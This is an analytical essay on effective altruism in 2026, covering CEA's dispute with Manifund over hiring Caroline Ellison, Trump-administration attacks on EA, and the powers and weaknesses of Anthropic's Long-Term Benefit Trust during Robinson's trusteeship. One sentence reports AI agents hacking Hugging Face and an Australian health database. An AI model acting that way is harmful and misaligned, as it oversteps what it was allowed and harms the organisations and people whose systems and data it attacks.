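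Robinson replied within twelve days on the forum of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He said he believed in second chances and had briefly managed a funder's criminal justice reform programme. But he said that trust from a community someone has harmed "has to be earned, not simply extended", and that Ellison had moved very quickly from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over money and philanthropy. He said CEA would not give a finance job to anyone with a recent conviction for financial fraud, whatever the effect on its reputation. He also objected that Chen and Ellison had made a decision by themselves that affected many others.

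CEA would therefore stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes "for the foreseeable future", for example by refusing it recruiting booths at events. Robinson acknowledged that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire whom it liked. Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, called the decision a ban, which is stronger than what Robinson wrote.

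Austin Chen called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. He pointed out that Manifund had two full-time staff and moved about $10 million a year, a tiny part of EA's total. But the hire had put Manifund itself at risk, and he had said publicly that it might have to close.

Manifund was already in litigation with the FTX estate over $1.5 million (Piancey 2026, *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*). Chen says a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund paid for a scheme in which successful users of a prediction market chose charities to support. Manifund distributed most of the money and offered to return the rest. EV, by contrast, had repaid everything it received from FTX in 2022. Charities that had already passed the money on were in a harder position, but the dispute made this an especially bad time to ask donors for more trust.

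Robinson was right about the job, because Chen could have helped Ellison rebuild her life without putting her so close to other people's donations. The pseudonym, which Robinson's statement did not mention, strengthens his case. For two months Manifund's users dealt with "Carol" without knowing who she was, so they could not decide whether to trust her. Chen acknowledged that using the pseudonym had made the charity less transparent, but still thought it had been the right choice.

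Robinson ruled out finance and philanthropy as the place to start earning trust back, but did not say what would count as earning it or how long that should take. Ellison's case was also not a hard test of whether EA has become less trusting, because everyone knew what she had done. Bankman-Fried had no criminal conviction when EA embraced him, and EV's later screening tool would probably have flagged her but missed him.

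The dispute also brought FTX back into discussion just as CEA was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about the exchange, with Julia Garner as Ellison.

CEA's own conduct has also damaged trust. Several staff failed to act on inappropriate material about a colleague in a document submitted with a personnel complaint in autumn 2024. CEA began to investigate only after the colleague approached its legal team in August 2025. Robinson has apologised for the staff's failure to act. He accepted that he and CEA had caused real harm in handling a sexual harassment matter, and said that training alone would not fix CEA's culture.

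### The political attacks of autumn 2026

EA's reputation became a national political issue in the same month as the Manifund dispute. On 15 September, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior Trump administration figures had begun attacking the movement after a series of public warnings about the dangers of AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was also running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) described in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* an effort to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

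The Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a memo circulated in the White House accused the movement of putting shrimp before families. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said organisations linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for stricter AI regulation.

Sacks is right that EA money supports a good deal of work on AI risk, but that does not show that the risk is imaginary. Singer replied that EA's warnings had proved sound, citing recent cases in which AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian health database. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that other critics of the administration called its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. EA had little support on the left either. Futrelle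 (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the alarmism Trump complained of.

Robinson told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He thinks EA's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes misunderstand them, and he thinks the movement can explain its reasoning better. This is consistent with his 2025 view that EA had suffered by leaving its critics to describe it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, also welcomed the attention but was less troubled by the lack of a central voice. He thought it good that EA has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold.

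Singer cites *The Economist* as finding that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, which is some evidence for Robinson's optimism. But people who choose to learn about a movement may already be sympathetic to it, so explaining EA could persuade fewer of the people who haven't.

Some people oppose EA even though they understand it well enough. CEA advised the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, before the charity appeared on *The Daily Show*. Robinson can explain that caring about shrimp does not mean neglecting families, which is a fair answer to the memo's caricature. He will find it harder to persuade people who understand that EA gives weight to the suffering of shrimp and think it should not.

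## Robinson's term on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Until January 2026, Robinson was a direct link between Anthropic and effective altruism, as head of CEA and a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Months later, Trump's allies turned against both the company and the movement.

### How the Trust works

Stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors turn down profit for the public's sake, but it gives the public no way to make them do so.

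When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that a company's decisions can harm the wider public, which, unlike customers and workers, can't bargain with the company. It said this problem matters more for AI than for most products because AI might threaten the public's security or survival, and laws had not kept up with the technology. Anthropic therefore wanted some directors to answer to somebody other than investors.

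Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock has no real financial value, but it lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven. By October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of those seats, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

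The Trust has five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares, take none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen new members themselves, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year so that the trustees regularly reconsider whether each of them should stay.

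Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees advise the company's leaders but have no authority over strategy or daily management.

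Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe" and justifies it by saying that the Trust is an experiment. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages when they described the design.

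### If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous

Suppose Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous. The trustees could raise their concerns with the board but could not forbid the release themselves. The four directors they elect could outvote the other three to delay the release or, as a last resort, to replace the chief executive. If those four sided with management, the trustees could remove them and elect others.

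This works only if the Trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could have settled a tied vote on the release, but probably not one on his own dismissal.

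Stockholders who opposed the trustees could try to use the failsafe, and staff could threaten to leave. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to go to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees could lose in the same way even if every legal document favoured them.

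### What is public about Robinson's term

Robinson was running EV US when he became a founding trustee. The other founding trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation; Kanika Bahl, head of the global health charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the group. Trustees serve one-year terms, so his colleagues must have reappointed Robinson at least twice.

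Shah has credited Robinson and Bahl with helping to build the Trust "from the ground up" and appoint directors such as Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Robinson's vote on either appointment is not public. In April 2026, after Robinson had left, the Trust chose another director, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Robinson's and Bahl's terms had ended, but gave no reason. In a statement for the announcement, Robinson said he admired the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit, and had been impressed by "the degree to which that commitment has endured" as the company grew.

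This appears to be his only public statement about the Trust. He gave no example of a decision the trustees had influenced and did not say whether they had ever disagreed with management. Departing trustees usually praise the company in its own announcements, so his praise is weak evidence that Anthropic is safe. His silence since then is not evidence of a quarrel either.

### Who serves now

The same announcement named Robinson's successor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Cuéllar served for about seven months, then in August became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to take the job but did not mention a waiting period between the two roles.

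There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. But his move shows a weakness in the rules, because a trustee with no shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave the Trust would solve most of this problem.

Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, became a trustee in July 2026. Anthropic said he would also contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. They joined Shah, who still chairs the Trust, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was vacant in late October.

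Shah is the only founding trustee left. None of the four current trustees has built a career in AI safety, as Christiano had, so they may depend more on Anthropic's own experts to tell them how dangerous a model is.

### Does the Trust bind Anthropic?

Anthropic argues that directors chosen by the Trust have a reason to consider the public as well as investors. It expects the trustees to matter when the stakes are highest, for example by making sure that leaders test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It does not expect them to interfere in ordinary business, where it thinks safety and profit usually go together.

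Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule it, and outsiders couldn't judge how easily without knowing how large a majority they needed. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to form that majority. They might never have to use that power, because trustees who knew they could lose their own powers might avoid upsetting investors.

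Stein-Perlman also suspected that Anthropic was hiding weak terms, because it could have published a percentage with almost no downside. He asked it to publish the Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, or at least to let an auditor read it and report. Companies keep contracts private for many reasons, so the secrecy did not prove him right. But Anthropic was using the Trust as a reason for people to have confidence in the company, so it needed to give them some way to check.

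He worried more than he should have about another clause, which allows the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders to enforce the Trust Agreement. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take negligent trustees to court. Because the Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries, Delaware law allows the agreement to give this right to others. Still, it is odd that the company and its investors are the ones Morley and colleagues name as able to enforce a trust for humanity's benefit.

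Stein-Perlman accepted, with good reason, that somebody might need power over the trustees. Fortune compared arrangements like Anthropic's with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. Several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever in a dispute over the brand's politics. Trustees whom nobody can remove might also do damage, so the important questions are who can overrule them and how hard it is.

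Much of this was still unclear in October 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to go public. The writer loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement. The trustees had also signed an unpublished voting agreement that might limit their choice of directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal report by Theo Francis, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October.

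Four days later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States, set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
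| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% gives them control of the board seats not chosen by the Trust and of most other matters that stockholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that Class T has no expiry date. The founders lose their special vote if their joint company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

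These terms address part of Stein-Perlman's argument. Amazon and Google cannot use their Class N shares to outvote anyone, and public investors can never outvote the founders, so the Trust is much better protected from outside investors than he feared.

The Trust is less well protected from insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Two of those founders are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who also chairs the board. The Trust is supposed to be a check on the company's leaders, but those leaders can help remove that check. Needing the employees' support is an obstacle, though perhaps a small one in a crisis, since OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive.

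Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq rules. Because the Trust controls most board seats, the company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. In KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Reuters journalists Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber report that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its control of board seats has allowed an executive a formal role in nominations, although the Trust still elects its own directors.

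The Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, which is a considerable power, and its influence should grow once enough founders leave. But Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the current trustees' careers support that description. There is no public example of the Trust making Anthropic do something the company's leaders opposed. Until there is, its strongest effect may be on which directors are present when the founders already have doubts.

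### Should the head of CEA have been a trustee?

One commenter on Effective Ventures' announcement of Robinson's CEA job feared that his trusteeship would deter criticism of Anthropic, but thought his ability outweighed this risk. The commenter was more confident in the objection about Anthropic than in the one about his ties to Open Philanthropy. Another commenter wanted EA organisations to try very hard to avoid entanglements with AI companies, however well-intentioned the companies seemed.

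The forum user Larks explained how such pressure could work without anyone behaving badly. Helen Toner had been a director of OpenAI while working at a research centre, and her mild criticism of the company in a report became a possible means of forcing her off its board. Larks argued that she would probably have written the report differently had she known this could happen, and that the centre would have faced no such pressure under a leader without an OpenAI seat.

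Robinson's position had a similar weakness, because his term came up for renewal every year and the trustees had to consult Anthropic's leaders about appointments. If CEA had criticised the company harshly, he might have found it harder to stay on the trust. He owned no Anthropic shares, so the concern was about influence and loyalty more than money.

The defence that Robinson's ability outweighed the drawback of his ties to Anthropic does not fully answer the objection, because it only compares him with a less able chief executive who had no such ties. He could also have taken the CEA job and left the Trust. There was a case for staying, since the Trust was new and he already knew the company, but that case rests on Anthropic's needs rather than CEA's.

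Robinson's promise to recuse himself covered only conflicts between EV and CEA. There appears to be no equivalent public rule for decisions involving Anthropic, such as whether to let the company recruit at a conference or how CEA should respond to a controversy about Anthropic's models. Such a rule would have been easy to adopt, and CEA should have published one.

Nobody has shown that Robinson's tie to Anthropic silenced anyone. Stein-Perlman published his criticism of the Trust on CEA's forum while Robinson was a trustee, so outsiders could criticize Anthropic there. This is weaker evidence that CEA's employees felt free to do the same, because they had more reason to worry about embarrassing their boss.

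### Effective altruism's ties to Anthropic

Robinson's departure ended the clearest overlap in leadership, but others remain. Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell. The philosopher Émile Torres, a hostile critic of effective altruism, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres also describes Dario Amodei as one of the first effective altruists and expects the share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

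The description of Anthropic is an exaggeration, since the company mostly builds and sells AI. The prediction about money is more plausible. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Each stake is roughly 1.4% of the company, worth around $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, so their gifts could total about $120 billion. The pledges do not commit the money to EA causes, but 1% of it would roughly match everything Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

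Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. The piece was published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and nobody appears to have published a direct reply.

The best answer is that keeping away from Anthropic would not stop it. Somebody will choose its directors, and it is better if the people choosing take catastrophic risks seriously. Anthropic defends itself in a similar way, arguing that a company has to build leading models to do the most useful safety research and push its rivals towards higher standards. EA has also supported stricter regulation despite its ties to the industry, and the Trump administration has complained about that support.

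This is a good reason for some people in EA to work with AI companies, but not for the movement's main institutions to depend on them. Someone who supports regulation may still hesitate to call for a halt that would hurt Anthropic, especially if their employer hopes for donations from its founders. It is also hard for outsiders to assess the influence that people have from inside a company. Robinson spent more than two years in a position to see how seriously Anthropic took its promises. He could reasonably keep the company's secrets, but he has publicly told the movement he leads nothing about this beyond a few sentences of praise.
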